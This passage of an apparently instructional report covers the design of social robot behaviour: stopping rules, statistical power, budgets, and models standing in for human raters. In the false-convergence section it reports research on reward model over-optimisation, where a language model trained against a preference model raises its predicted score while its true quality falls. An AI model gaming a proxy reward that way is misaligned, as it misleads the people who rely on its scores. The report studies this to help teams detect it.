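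If the robot adapts to each person, Ana, Ben and Cleo can each have their favourite way of being passed, but only when it meets them one at a time. If they are in the hallway together, the robot still has to choose one way of passing them all.

### False convergence

Sometimes the results stop changing before the behaviour is good. A search that makes only small changes can get stuck near its starting point, as in the remote control example, where rounds were spent refining a frontal approach. Once the versions are almost identical, the designers may conclude that they have found the best behaviour, even though they have just stopped trying different ones.

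Starting again from a very different version is a good way to check a result. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), each participant went through the whole search twice. If two searches end with similar settings, the result probably doesn't depend on where they began. If they end far apart, the team can ask the person to compare the two results, since the person may prefer one or may not care about the difference.

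Repeated revision can also reduce a robot's behaviour to whatever nobody dislikes. Suppose seven raters give a wave a 5 and three give it a 2, for an average of 4.1, while all ten give a small nod a 3. A team that drops every version that attracts complaints will choose the nod, even though most people love the wave. The team would then stop revising because the complaints had stopped. This may partly explain Pepper's move from arm gestures to nods. To catch the problem, a team can track how many raters give the top score and how many different movements the robot still makes.

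The third kind of false convergence comes from relying too heavily on a preference model. Suppose 100 gestures are equally good, and the model's predictions are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The gesture with the highest prediction will look about 1.25 points better than it is. Training a robot against the model repeats this selection thousands of times, so it tends to find behaviours whose predicted scores are too high, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

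Collecting new answers from people in each round should help, since they can correct the model where it is wrong. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on a small language model that answered written instructions. A much larger model replaced the human raters and, in each of four rounds, compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a preference model on these comparisons, then trained the small model to score well on it.

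In the first round, too much training against the preference model pushed the language model's true score, as measured by the large model, below zero. Over the following rounds, the predicted and true scores came closer together. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

The best results came from training the preference model on the answers from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When the researchers instead kept training the latest version, it over-optimised in the second round and did not recover, with an average true score at or below zero in the last two rounds. A team that stopped because scores were no longer rising would have kept a damaged model when a restart could have improved it.

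The study involved no people or robots, and the large model's preferences never changed, so keeping every old answer may work less well with a panel whose preferences drift. It still gives a reason to save the original robot behaviour and to compare predictions with fresh ratings in every round. If the predicted score rises but people's ratings don't, the team should stop training against the model. Lee and colleagues found that checking the model's error on old answers can't replace this comparison with fresh ratings.

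### Choosing a stopping rule

| Rule | Stops too early if | Continues too long if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of rounds | The robot is still improving | The robot stopped improving long ago |
| Smallest gain worth having | Chance hides a gain, or one revision fails | Raters become more generous |
| Raters can't tell versions apart | There are too few raters, or they disagree | Raters notice differences they don't care about |
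| No question is worth its cost | The model is overconfident | The designers set the cost too low |
| The user says "done" | The user is tired or doesn't know the robot could do better | The user hopes for a change the robot can't make |

Fixing the number of rounds in advance makes a study easier to budget for and prevents the team from stopping at a conveniently good result. In the 2026 exoskeleton study, people chose between two settings 20 times in each search. But the right number depends on how much there is to learn. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) adjusted only step length for three people and had narrowed down each person's preference after five trials. Each person then ranked three step lengths without knowing which one the software predicted they would prefer, and all three rankings matched the predicted order. The chance of this happening with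 random rankings is 1 in 216. A search over several settings would probably need more than five trials.

A team that stops when the gain is too small has to allow for chance. Suppose it uses a new group of 50 raters each round and stops if the average rises by less than 0.2 points. With the typical chance difference of 0.14 points between groups, it would stop despite a real gain of 0.3 points about one time in four. Requiring two small gains in a row would cut this to less than 6% if both revisions really gained 0.3 points. It would also make the team less likely to stop because of a temporary setback like the dip in Pepper's ratings. However, the team would run an extra round when the robot really has stopped improving.

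An even split between two versions is weak evidence that they are equally good. If 70% of all users prefer the new version, a group of twelve will still give it seven votes or fewer more than a quarter of the time. An even split can also mean that half the raters strongly prefer each version. The team can distinguish indifference from strong but divided preferences by asking the same people again without telling them which version is which. If the raters are indifferent, they will repeat their choices only about half the time, and the team can stop. Raters with strong opinions will usually repeat their choices, and the team should then consider offering both versions.

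Letting the user decide when to stop makes sense when the robot is for that user alone. Dennler and colleagues' search method, for example, runs until the user is finished. But users may finish for many reasons. In the study by Ou and colleagues, participants could stop from the fifth round onwards by saying they were satisfied, and the software stopped them after 20 rounds. Average satisfaction with the summaries was 57 out of 100 for people who rated one at a time and 64 for those who compared two, so many were far from fully satisfied. The pay was fixed for each version of the task, which gave participants a reason to finish early.

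The way people gave feedback also affected how long they continued. Those who rated one result at a time went through significantly more rounds than those who compared two or rated several at once. The rating and comparison versions used different search methods, which may explain part of this. Still, a small number of rounds doesn't prove that a robot learned quickly.

Combining rules can prevent some of these errors. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) describes a search for each person's preferred room temperature. One of its stopping conditions required the expected benefit of another question to be tiny for three rounds in a row, the chosen temperature to have settled, and the person to be satisfied in the last two rounds. A tired person who says they are satisfied can't end that search while the temperature is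 still changing. But all three signs could also appear if the search had got stuck.

A sensible plan for a social robot is to set a maximum number of rounds based on the budget, allow the team to stop earlier if two rounds in a row bring only small gains, and make at least one attempt from a different starting point. The team should then keep the version with the best results, which may not be the latest, and test it with people who had no part in choosing it.

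## Confirming that the last version is better

By the end of a cycle, a team usually has a version it wants to keep and ratings that have risen. Luck alone can raise ratings, and a team that chooses versions by their scores is more likely to keep one that scored well by luck than one that scored badly by luck.

### How luck makes scores rise

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, and 50 new people each give one rating in every round. The average for a round has a standard error of 1.1 / √50 = 0.16 points, so it will typically be about that far from the average the team would get by asking everybody. The difference between two rounds' averages includes both errors, so its standard error is 0.22 points. Even if the designers changed nothing, the second round's average would be at least 0.22 points higher than the first's about one time in six.

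Choosing the version with the highest average tends to exaggerate how good that version is. If five versions are equally good, the chosen one will appear about 0.18 points better than it is, because the highest of five random errors is on average 1.16 standard errors above zero. With 20 versions, the figure is 0.29 points. The exaggeration is smaller when one version is clearly the best, because it would have had the highest average even without random error.

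Designers can also mistake chance for improvement when they pick the lowest-scoring behaviours to revise. If 50 equally good gestures get 20 ratings each, the ten with the lowest averages will score about a third of a point below their true level. If the designers revise those ten and test them again, the scores will probably rise by about a third of a point even if the revisions did nothing.

Significance tests don't solve the problem if the team runs many of them. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, give the standard calculation. If there is no real difference, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of producing at least one false success. This falls to 12% if the tests look for differences in both directions and the team counts only those that favour the new version. Testing one growing set of answers five times, and stopping at the first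 significant result, gives about a 14% chance of a false success. Measuring three qualities for five types of gesture takes 15 tests, which would produce at least one false success more than half the time if they were independent.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a 5% threshold becomes 1% for each. The correction works only if the team counts every test. Designers who tried three ways of excluding careless raters, but remember only the one that worked, will correct for too few tests.

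### How many raters the test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real gain of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For two separate groups of raters, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / gain²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1.1 and a gain of 0.3 points, n is about 211, or 422 people altogether.

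If the same people rate both versions, the team multiplies n by (1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two ratings. This accounts for generous raters being generous to both versions. With a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 106 people, a quarter of the total needed for separate groups. It would need 169 people with a correlation of 0.2 and 42 with a correlation of 0.8.

| Gain to detect | Raters per version, separate groups | Raters in all, if each sees both (r = 0.5) |
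| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 76 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 211 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 237 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 950 |

In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) work through a similar comparison, between a robot tutor and a human one. For an expected difference of 0.46 standard deviations, about half a point on the scale used here, they calculate that a study needs 76 people per group, or 40 in total if everyone has both tutors.

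The hardest number to choose is the expected gain. Selection has probably inflated the gain seen during the rounds. If the gain was 0.5 points in the rounds but is really 0.3, a test with 76 raters per version would have a 39% chance of detecting it. Bartlett and colleagues recommend conservative estimates, because small pilot studies vary widely and journals prefer to publish significant results. A team could instead plan for the smallest gain that would make the new version worth adopting, which doesn't depend on the earlier scores.

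A test with too few raters usually misses a real gain, and when it does detect one, the estimate is too large. With 50 raters per version and a true gain of 0.3, the power is only 28%. The observed gain has to reach 0.43 to be significant, so every significant gain is an overestimate, and the average one is 0.57. Researchers call this the winner's curse.

Low power also makes a success less believable. Suppose 20 out of 100 revisions really gain 0.3 points and the rest gain nothing. Tests with 80% power would detect 16 of the 20 real gains, along with about two false ones. With 28% power, they would detect only five or six real gains and the same two false ones, so about a quarter of the apparent successes would be false.

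With a very large sample, even a gain too small to matter can pass the test. If 2,000 people online rate both versions, a gain of 0.05 points will be statistically significant, though probably of no practical importance. The team should therefore report the size of the gain and its margin of error, as well as whether it was significant.

### When each rater judges many clips

In each round, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 ratings of Pepper's gestures from only 50 people. Twenty ratings from one person are not independent. A generous person will tend to rate all 20 gestures highly, so the last few ratings add little information beyond the first few.

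The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the earlier example about Pepper. Generosity then accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the total variance of 1.1² = 1.21, which leaves 0.72 for everything else. The variance of a round's average is

0.49 / 50 + 0.72 / 1,000 = 0.0105

which gives a standard error of 0.10. That is better than the 0.16 from one rating each, but nowhere near the 0.035 that 1,000 independent ratings would give. In effect, the 1,000 ratings are worth about 115. If a team ignored this and compared two fresh groups who had rated identical behaviour, it would find a "significant" difference about half the time. Showing each person 200 clips would hardly help, because the first term depends only on the number of people.

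This affects how much of Pepper's improvement to believe. Each rater saw four gestures from each category, so on the same assumptions the difference between two rounds within a category has a standard error of about 0.16. The gain of 0.78 in the relevance of encouragement gestures is nearly five times that. The largest gain in expressiveness, 0.32, is only about twice the standard error, and the smaller ones could have come from a more generous final group. Lee and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every category and quality, but they compared rounds using the average rating for each phrase, which doesn't account for the same people having rated many of the phrases. The improvement in all five categories is also only weak evidence that the gestures got better, because a more generous group would have rated all five higher.

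If each rater judges both versions, the rater's general leniency cancels out and extra clips become more useful. But people still differ in how much they like the change. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rest of the variation averages out over clips. With ten clips of each version per person, the team would need about 30 raters instead of 106 to detect a gain of 0.3, and it would still need about 22 however many clips it showed.

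Statisticians usually handle such data with a mixed model, which estimates the differences between raters and the effect of the version together. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a study that used a mixed model designed for ratings, which doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 27 people, estimated 28 using a simulation, and recruited 32. They based the figure of 27 on a one-sided test, which needs fewer people but can't detect a change for the worse. A team checking its own revision should use a two-sided test, because the revision may well have made the robot worse.

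### The field's record

Planning of this kind has been rare in research on human-robot interaction. Bartlett and colleagues found 68 papers with experiments at two conferences in 2019 and 2020. Five reported a power analysis, and only three had done it before collecting data. One of the three reported a required sample of under 250 people and recruited 49.

Leichtmann and colleagues examined nine meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They give the median sample size for four of these, and it ranged from 21 to 37 people. If everyone in a study of that size rated both versions, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 would be roughly one in four with 21 people and a little over one in three with 37. Small studies can still detect large effects, but Leichtmann and colleagues report that most effects in the field seem to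 be small to moderate.

Some researchers calculate power after the study instead. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a 41% chance that data from 25 people would clearly support the hypothesis in one main comparison, and 90% power for a different measure in a follow-up experiment. It is good that the paper discloses the 41%, but Bartlett and colleagues warn against calculating power from the effect a study observed, because an effect that is large by luck also makes the calculated power high.

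Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, checked 110 papers from the field's main conference that used Likert scales, questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with a set of statements. Only three had both a properly designed scale and properly tested results. The standard is strict, and failing it doesn't make a finding wrong. Some faults were mild, such as reporting the mean of a single item, which the sample-size calculations above also do.

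Eleven percent of the papers tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for multiple comparisons. When Schrum and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, an average of 40% of the results in these papers were no longer significant. The correction is conservative, so some of those results may still be real.

The best evidence would come from repeating the experiments, which few researchers have done. Leichtmann and colleagues describe how Ullman and colleagues came to doubt one of their own studies, which had only 42 participants. The study tested whether people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions, according to *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023). Ullman and colleagues repeated it with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the original robot, and with 396 people online. All three studies failed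 to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding was a false positive. The change of robot or the move online might explain two of the failures, but not the one with the original robot.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Leichtmann and colleagues mention a replication in Germany, the United States and Mexico that used a robot as the partner and confirmed an effect from psychology on how people share a task. The researchers also wanted to test people's perceptions of the robot, but two of the three sites lost that data.

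These cases are too few to estimate how many findings would hold up. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, described the size of the problem as unknown. Its organisers want many laboratories to repeat important experiments with real robots, as psychologists have done with their own experiments. The follow-up workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), was still working out which studies to repeat.

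### Designing the final test

Before recruiting anyone, the team should write down which comparison it will make. For the remote control robot, it could plan to compare the last version, which stops at 0.95 metres, with the original, which stops at 0.8, using one overall rating from each of 106 people. The team should also state which raters it will exclude and when it will stop collecting answers. Leichtmann and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds no overall effect and keeps looking until one appears among men over 52 in Upper Austria. With a written plan, the team can still look for such patterns, but it can't present one as the result it was testing for.

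The overall rating can be the average of the answers to several related questions. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four questions for anything as complex as trust or sociability, because errors in single answers tend to average out. If answers to four questions correlate at 0.6, averaging them cuts the number of raters needed by about 30%, provided ratings improve by the same amount on each question.

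The raters should be intended users who took no part in the rounds, and the situations should also be new. Pepper would need phrases that nobody had commented on, and the remote control robot could approach a sofa or a kitchen chair. Using only a few situations limits the test no matter how many people take part. If the true gain varies between phrases with a standard deviation of 0.6, testing ten phrases leaves a standard error of 0.19 from the choice of phrases alone.

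Each person should meet the first and last versions in the same session. The team can't reuse the scores from the first round, because different people gave them and they may have been low by chance, which could be partly why the designers began revising. As in the earlier rounds, the team should balance the order of the versions and hide which is newer. If the team also wants to know which round helped, it can include a middle version, but the plan should treat that as a separate question.

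If the result with 106 raters is a gain of 0.1 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the new version could be slightly worse or as good as the team hoped. The team shouldn't conclude that the versions are equal. It also can't just recruit another 50 people and test again, because a second test raises the chance of finding a gain by luck. If it revises the robot further, it will need new raters for the next final test, so it makes sense to keep some people and situations in reserve.

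Even a clear average gain can leave some people worse off. If the true gain averages 0.3 points and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 27% of people are better served by the old version, though the overall test would still count as a success. To find these people, the team can have each rater compare several pairs of clips and see who keeps favouring the old version.

The team should also identify in advance which groups the new version might serve worse. A robot that now stops further away may be harder to reach from a wheelchair, and one that speaks more softly may be harder for some older people to hear. If only 20 of the 106 raters use wheelchairs, the estimate for them has a margin of error of about half a point, which is too wide to rule out real harm. The team would have to recruit a higher proportion of wheelchair users than is found in the population. If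 wheelchair users prefer the old distance, the designers can keep it as a setting.

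## What a cycle costs and whether models can replace raters

The final test of the remote control robot needs 106 people to meet the robot in person. A team should work out the cost of that test before the first round, or it may spend its money on revisions and have none left to test them.

### What a round uses up

Every round takes time from raters and from the staff who prepare the behaviours, read the answers and revise the robot. A live round also occupies the robot, a room and the people who run the sessions. An ethics board usually has to approve the study before it starts, and the team has to tell anyone it records that they are being recorded. If the approval covers only one version of the behaviour, the team may have to apply again before the next round, so the first application should describe the full range of planned changes.

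Live recordings can yield little material. For *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic rubbish bin around a university café for one to two hours a day over five days. A researcher steered it by joystick from a corner, sitting with a laptop to look like a student, and flyers at the entrances told people about the filming. The robot made 106 approaches, and the encounters lasted 13.3 seconds on average, which gives less than 24 minutes of interaction from at least five hours in the café. Two experts then labelled the recordings in two-second steps.

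### Two budgets

Online raters are fairly cheap. In *What is your pricing?*, Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. It adds a fee of one third for universities and charities, or about 43% for companies. CloudResearch, a competitor, has a minimum of $7.50 an hour and suggests $10 for fast results, with fees of 25% and 40%. Older papers often give costs for Amazon Mechanical Turk, but these are no use for planning now because the service closed on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

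Each budget below covers five rounds and a final test with 106 people. In the online cycle, 50 new people take part in each round, as in the study of Pepper's gestures. They and the final raters each spend 20 minutes on the task, at $12 an hour plus the academic fee. In the live cycle, 12 people take part in each round, as in the remote control example. Everyone gets $20 per visit, and each visit takes two staff members an hour.

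Both budgets assume that staff cost $50 an hour and the robot costs $100 a day. Each round and the final test take three eight-hour days apiece for preparation, analysis and revision. The ethics application and questionnaire take four days. The online team needs the robot for one day of filming per round and one for the final test. The live team runs six visits a day. Apart from the online pay and fee, these figures are guesses, and a team should replace them with its own.

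| Item | Online cycle | Live cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' pay and platform fee | $1,900 | $3,320 |
| Staff to run the sessions | $0 | $16,600 |
| Preparation, analysis and revision | $7,200 | $7,200 |
| Ethics application and questionnaire | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Robot | $600 | $2,800 |
| Total | $11,300 | $31,520 |

The largest cost in the online cycle is the team's own work between rounds. Switching to CloudResearch at $10 an hour would save about $400, less than 4% of the total. In the live cycle, more than half the money goes to staff who run sessions, and the final test accounts for about half of the total. Each additional rater costs $5.33 online and about $137 live, so a team that wanted 50 people in each live round would spend about $58,000 altogether.

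The live cycle is also slower. If online answers take a day to arrive, the online cycle takes about five working weeks and the live one about nine, not counting the wait for ethics approval.

### How much people are willing to answer

Raters can also tire before the team's budget runs out. This was an early problem in interactive evolutionary computation, a method in which a person scores a set of designs and software combines the best ones to make the next set. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method and called fatigue its biggest remaining problem. People could normally score 10 or 20 sets at most, which is 200 to 400 judgements with 20 designs per set. Sounds and films are more tiring to rate than pictures because people have to play them one at a time and compare them from memory, and the same is true of a robot's gestures.

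Takagi describes several remedies, some more effective than others. Replacing a 100-point scale with five or seven points significantly reduced fatigue. The coarser scale is less precise, but in simulations this became a problem only after more sets than most people would sit through. Marking the best sound so far and letting people replay it also helped.

Predicting people's scores was less successful. Software could in principle go through 200 designs and show people only the 10 it predicted would score best. But when researchers used predicted scores to arrange designs on the screen, people were not significantly less tired, even though the predictions had done well in simulation. A faster search method needed fewer sets on test problems, but it also did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

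Four years later, Wang and Takagi (2005) still called fatigue the method's biggest technological hurdle in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues reduced the work more directly by asking the user to pick one favourite from a small part of a large set, and only once every few sets. This cut evaluations tenfold compared with a standard method.

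Some users reach their limit much sooner. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed videos of a kitchen robot to 10 people with paralysis to find out how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce its actions. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 choices. Participants had made about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

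The same people took about six minutes to say or write what they thought of the robot, and found this much less demanding. A language model turned their comments into rules for the robot, and occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what people wanted. A plain questionnaire took about four minutes, but people found it more mentally and physically demanding than commenting.

The study put pairwise choices at a disadvantage by requiring all 153 pairs of the 18 options. Identifying someone's favourite takes only about 4 bits of information, whereas ranking all 18 takes 52. If people choose correctly nine times in ten, 41 choices can carry up to 22 bits. In theory, a robot that looks only for the favourite and chooses its questions well could therefore finish within the half hour. Choices are also much less physical work than demonstrations. Participants in the study by Merker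 and colleagues rated the physical demand of queries at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for guiding the robot arm by hand.

If a team recruits new people for every round, patience limits how many behaviours each person can judge but not how many rounds the team can run. When the same panel or owner takes part in every round, their patience also limits the number of rounds. An owner willing to spend half an hour teaching a robot can complete five six-minute rounds.

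### CRISP, a robot with a model critic

A model can give criticism in minutes and without fatigue. *The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, 2026) describes CRISP, a system that uses a model's criticism in place of people's comments. CRISP starts from a written description of a situation and the file that specifies the robot's body. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, does both the writing and the criticism.

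CRISP first makes pictures of each joint in three positions to show the model what a change of angle looks like. The model plans the behaviour in steps, such as turning towards someone and raising an arm, and writes the joint angles for each step. A simulator then runs the behaviour and saves still images of the whole robot and close-ups of the moving part. From these images, the model either accepts the behaviour or describes a fault, such as a wave needing wrist movement. It then picks the step most closely related to the fault, or the earliest one if there are several, and proposes adjusting, adding or removing a joint movement.

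To find a better angle, CRISP tries two values in the proposed direction and one in the opposite direction, in case the proposal was wrong. The model scores each result from 1 to 10, and the search ends if any scores at least 8. Otherwise, CRISP draws three new values at random around the best one. It draws them close to that value if it scored 5 or more and further away if it scored less, with standard deviations of about 14 and 52 degrees for a humanoid called G1. If no value scores above 2, CRISP looks for a different joint to change.

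Lim and colleagues tested the system on five robots in four situations each. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each watched 36 simulated clips and answered three questions about every clip. If a clip took 40 seconds, a study of this size would cost about $320 at the recommended academic rate.

On a seven-point scale, CRISP averaged 4.5, the same system without revision averaged 3.8, and a version of GenEM adapted to control the joints directly averaged 3.4. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant, so people preferred the behaviours the model had revised. But the study didn't test a version revised from people's comments, so it doesn't show whether the model was as good a critic as a person. It also doesn't show how CRISP compares with the original GenEM, which builds behaviours from ready-made functions.

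Revision took 10 to 20 minutes per behaviour. One computer could therefore revise around 100 behaviours a day, while a round with people takes several days.

CRISP did worse than the adapted GenEM in two emotional scenes. In one, a sad person stood in front of a duck-shaped robot, and CRISP scored 3.9 and GenEM 4.4. In the other, someone cowered in front of the two-armed robot TIAGo. Lim and colleagues suggest that some people might want comfort at such moments and others a joke. If so, a better critic wouldn't solve the problem, because no single response would suit everyone. Chance may also have contributed, because only 30 people rated each robot.

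The still images are a more basic limitation. When a robot waves, CRISP saves an image each time the joint stops to change direction. A gentle wave and a frantic one can therefore produce identical images, and the model can't tell them apart. People who rated Pepper's gestures cared about this kind of difference. When the researchers removed the close-ups in a small test with the G1 robot, the number of successful waves fell from 4.6 to 2.6 out of 5.

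### What models miss about people

Some reactions don't show in what people say. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of Swedish conversations between 25 older adults and a Furhat robot. Five language models rated each conversation from the robot's point of view, based on an English translation, using statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". The study compared these ratings with the participants' own.

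For enjoyment, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, depending on the model. This is useful, but a simple program that scores text by its positive and negative words reached 0.67. The researchers measured comfort by asking whether the conversation had felt strange. For comfort, the correlations ranged from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger. Seven people had found it both very enjoyable and very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues think these people expressed the strangeness as curiosity, which the models counted as engagement.

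Each model gave nearly the same ratings when the researchers repeated the questions, so asking several times and averaging would not remove the error. A vote among the five models wouldn't help either, because they all made the same error. But the result rests on a single question whose scale the researchers had to reverse, so it needs checking with a fuller measure of discomfort.

A live pilot had similar results. Four members of the laboratory talked to a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Two of them discussed consciousness with it and rated the conversation 5 out of 5 for strangeness, while the model rated it 1. The model's enjoyment rating did fall from 4 to 2 when another participant said they no longer wanted to talk. A team that revised a companion robot to raise such a model's ratings could make the robot both more engaging and more unsettling.

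Models also make mistakes when interpreting people's behaviour. Bu and colleagues ran recordings of 30 of the café encounters through Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can process video. They prompted it to describe a person's behaviour and choose whether the robot should approach, leave or wait for a clearer signal. In 108 clips where software had detected a shift of gaze, 60% of the descriptions were correct. The model chose the right action in 73% or 74% of clips, depending on the prompt.

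At least 14 of the right actions must therefore have followed a wrong description. This may not matter for a robot that only has to decide whether to approach, but it matters a great deal for a critic, because designers use its description to decide what to change. The accuracy may also be slightly too high, since the expert who checked the answers could see the model's reasoning.

### Results with newer models

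More recent models can judge simple movements well. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Flash with human raters on animated human figures. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement), was 0.70 for clips of a single action, 0.35 for several actions in a row, and 0.10 when the model had to follow what particular body parts were doing at particular times. Raters make this last kind of judgement when they object, for example, to a stiff left arm at the end of a greeting.

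Cao and colleagues also conclude that the model ranks whole systems reliably, because its rankings closely matched people's in the two easier tests. But each test compared only three systems, and two random rankings of three systems agree one time in six. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) also compared only three versions of a system for generating videos of robot dogs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked them in the same order on all three qualities they rated, which is encouraging, but the versions may have been easy to tell apart.

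Models can miss differences that people notice. In *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026), 43 people compared animations from two methods and rated one method's animations more natural in 61% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the experiment. A model judge mostly reported ties. *RoboWorM* (2026) also found that current models struggle with details of space and timing in generated videos of robots.

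Specialised training for robotics hasn't solved the problem of judging social behaviour. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0 on recordings of people with social robots in their homes. The model had to decide whether the robot had made a social error, shown social skill or done neither. It was right 29.6% of the time from the transcript alone and 31.1% with a picture added, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The score was low partly because the model tended to label unremarkable moments as social skill. On a second task, identifying social attributes such as engagement, adding the picture reduced its accuracy from 38.2% to 34.2%.

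### Letting models screen and people decide

Models seem better at ruling out bad behaviour than at picking what someone would like best. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu and colleagues found that the vote by GPT-5.6 Sol missed people's first choices more than half the time, but chose something the person had marked as inappropriate only 11.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for random picking. This suggests having a model screen many versions and people judge the few that remain.

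*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for navigation. The researchers built a statistical model to predict how competent a robot would seem to people, and used it to search for better ways for the robot to move. In online ratings, these changes raised the perceived competence of poor behaviour by 83%. On the five-point scale they used, an average can rise that much only if it starts below 2.8, so the result is evidence that the method can repair bad behaviour, but not that it can choose between two good versions.

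Screening gestures with a model first could reduce the number that people have to judge. Suppose a team has 100 gestures, 20 of which people would like. If the model passes 80% of those 20 and 30% of the rest, 16 good gestures and 24 others remain. People then judge 40 gestures instead of 100, and the share of good ones has doubled from 20% to 40%.

If every gesture needs 20 ratings and each online rater gives 20, screening reduces the number of raters from 100 to 40 and saves $320, which is very little compared with the cost of staff. In a live study where each visitor sees six gestures, screening would save about 200 visits, or roughly $27,000. Screening is therefore useful in an online cycle mainly because it lets the team try more versions, while in a live cycle it may determine whether the team can afford the study.

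People will catch most of the bad gestures that the model passes. They can't catch its other mistakes unless the team looks for them.

| Problem | How to detect it |
| --- | --- |
| The model rejects good versions | Show people a random sample of the rejects |
| It misses bad timing | Double the speed of a good gesture and see whether its score falls |
| It approves behaviour that makes people uneasy | Ask people about unease separately from enjoyment |
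| It reports ties where people have a preference | Have people judge a sample of the ties |
| It passes versions that are all alike | Count the different movements before and after screening |

In the example, the model rejects 60 gestures, four of which are good. If it had picked 40 gestures at random, about 12 of the 60 rejects would be good. A team that showed people 20 of the rejects would expect to find one or two good ones if the screen works as intended, and about four if it is no better than chance. These numbers are small, so the team should add up the results over several rounds. The variety check matters because the models in *InterSocialBench* chose from a narrower range of actions than people did.

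Before using a model to screen behaviours, the team can have it score those from the first round and compare its scores with people's ratings. This costs almost nothing because the ratings already exist, but it gives only a rough estimate of how well the model agrees with people. With 50 gestures and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. The team should repeat the comparison in later rounds, especially if it revises the robot to raise the model's score, because the revisions may produce behaviours that the model rates highly but people don't.

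Using different models to write the behaviour and to judge it is also safer, because a model may favour its own work. CRISP used GPT-4o for both. To avoid this bias, Shankar and colleagues had a Google model write the robot's rules and an OpenAI model check their structure. This precaution doesn't help with mistakes that models from different companies share, such as the one about comfort.

Models can also help researchers word their questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to check whether different groups might interpret a question differently, so that researchers can reword it before anyone answers. Simulated answers are less suitable for deciding how many people the final test needs. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), two large comparisons found that the effects models predicted correlated moderately to strongly with those in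 people but were too large. If a model predicts a gain of 0.5 points and the true gain is 0.3, the team would recruit 38 people when it needs 106.

A team that relies on a commercial model should also plan for losing access to it. Weiner and Korpan wanted to compare their robotics model with the general Gemini models from an earlier study, but Google had already withdrawn them. If a model is withdrawn halfway through a cycle, the team will have to score the earlier versions of the robot's behaviour again with a replacement, and check the replacement against people's ratings before using it to reject any version.
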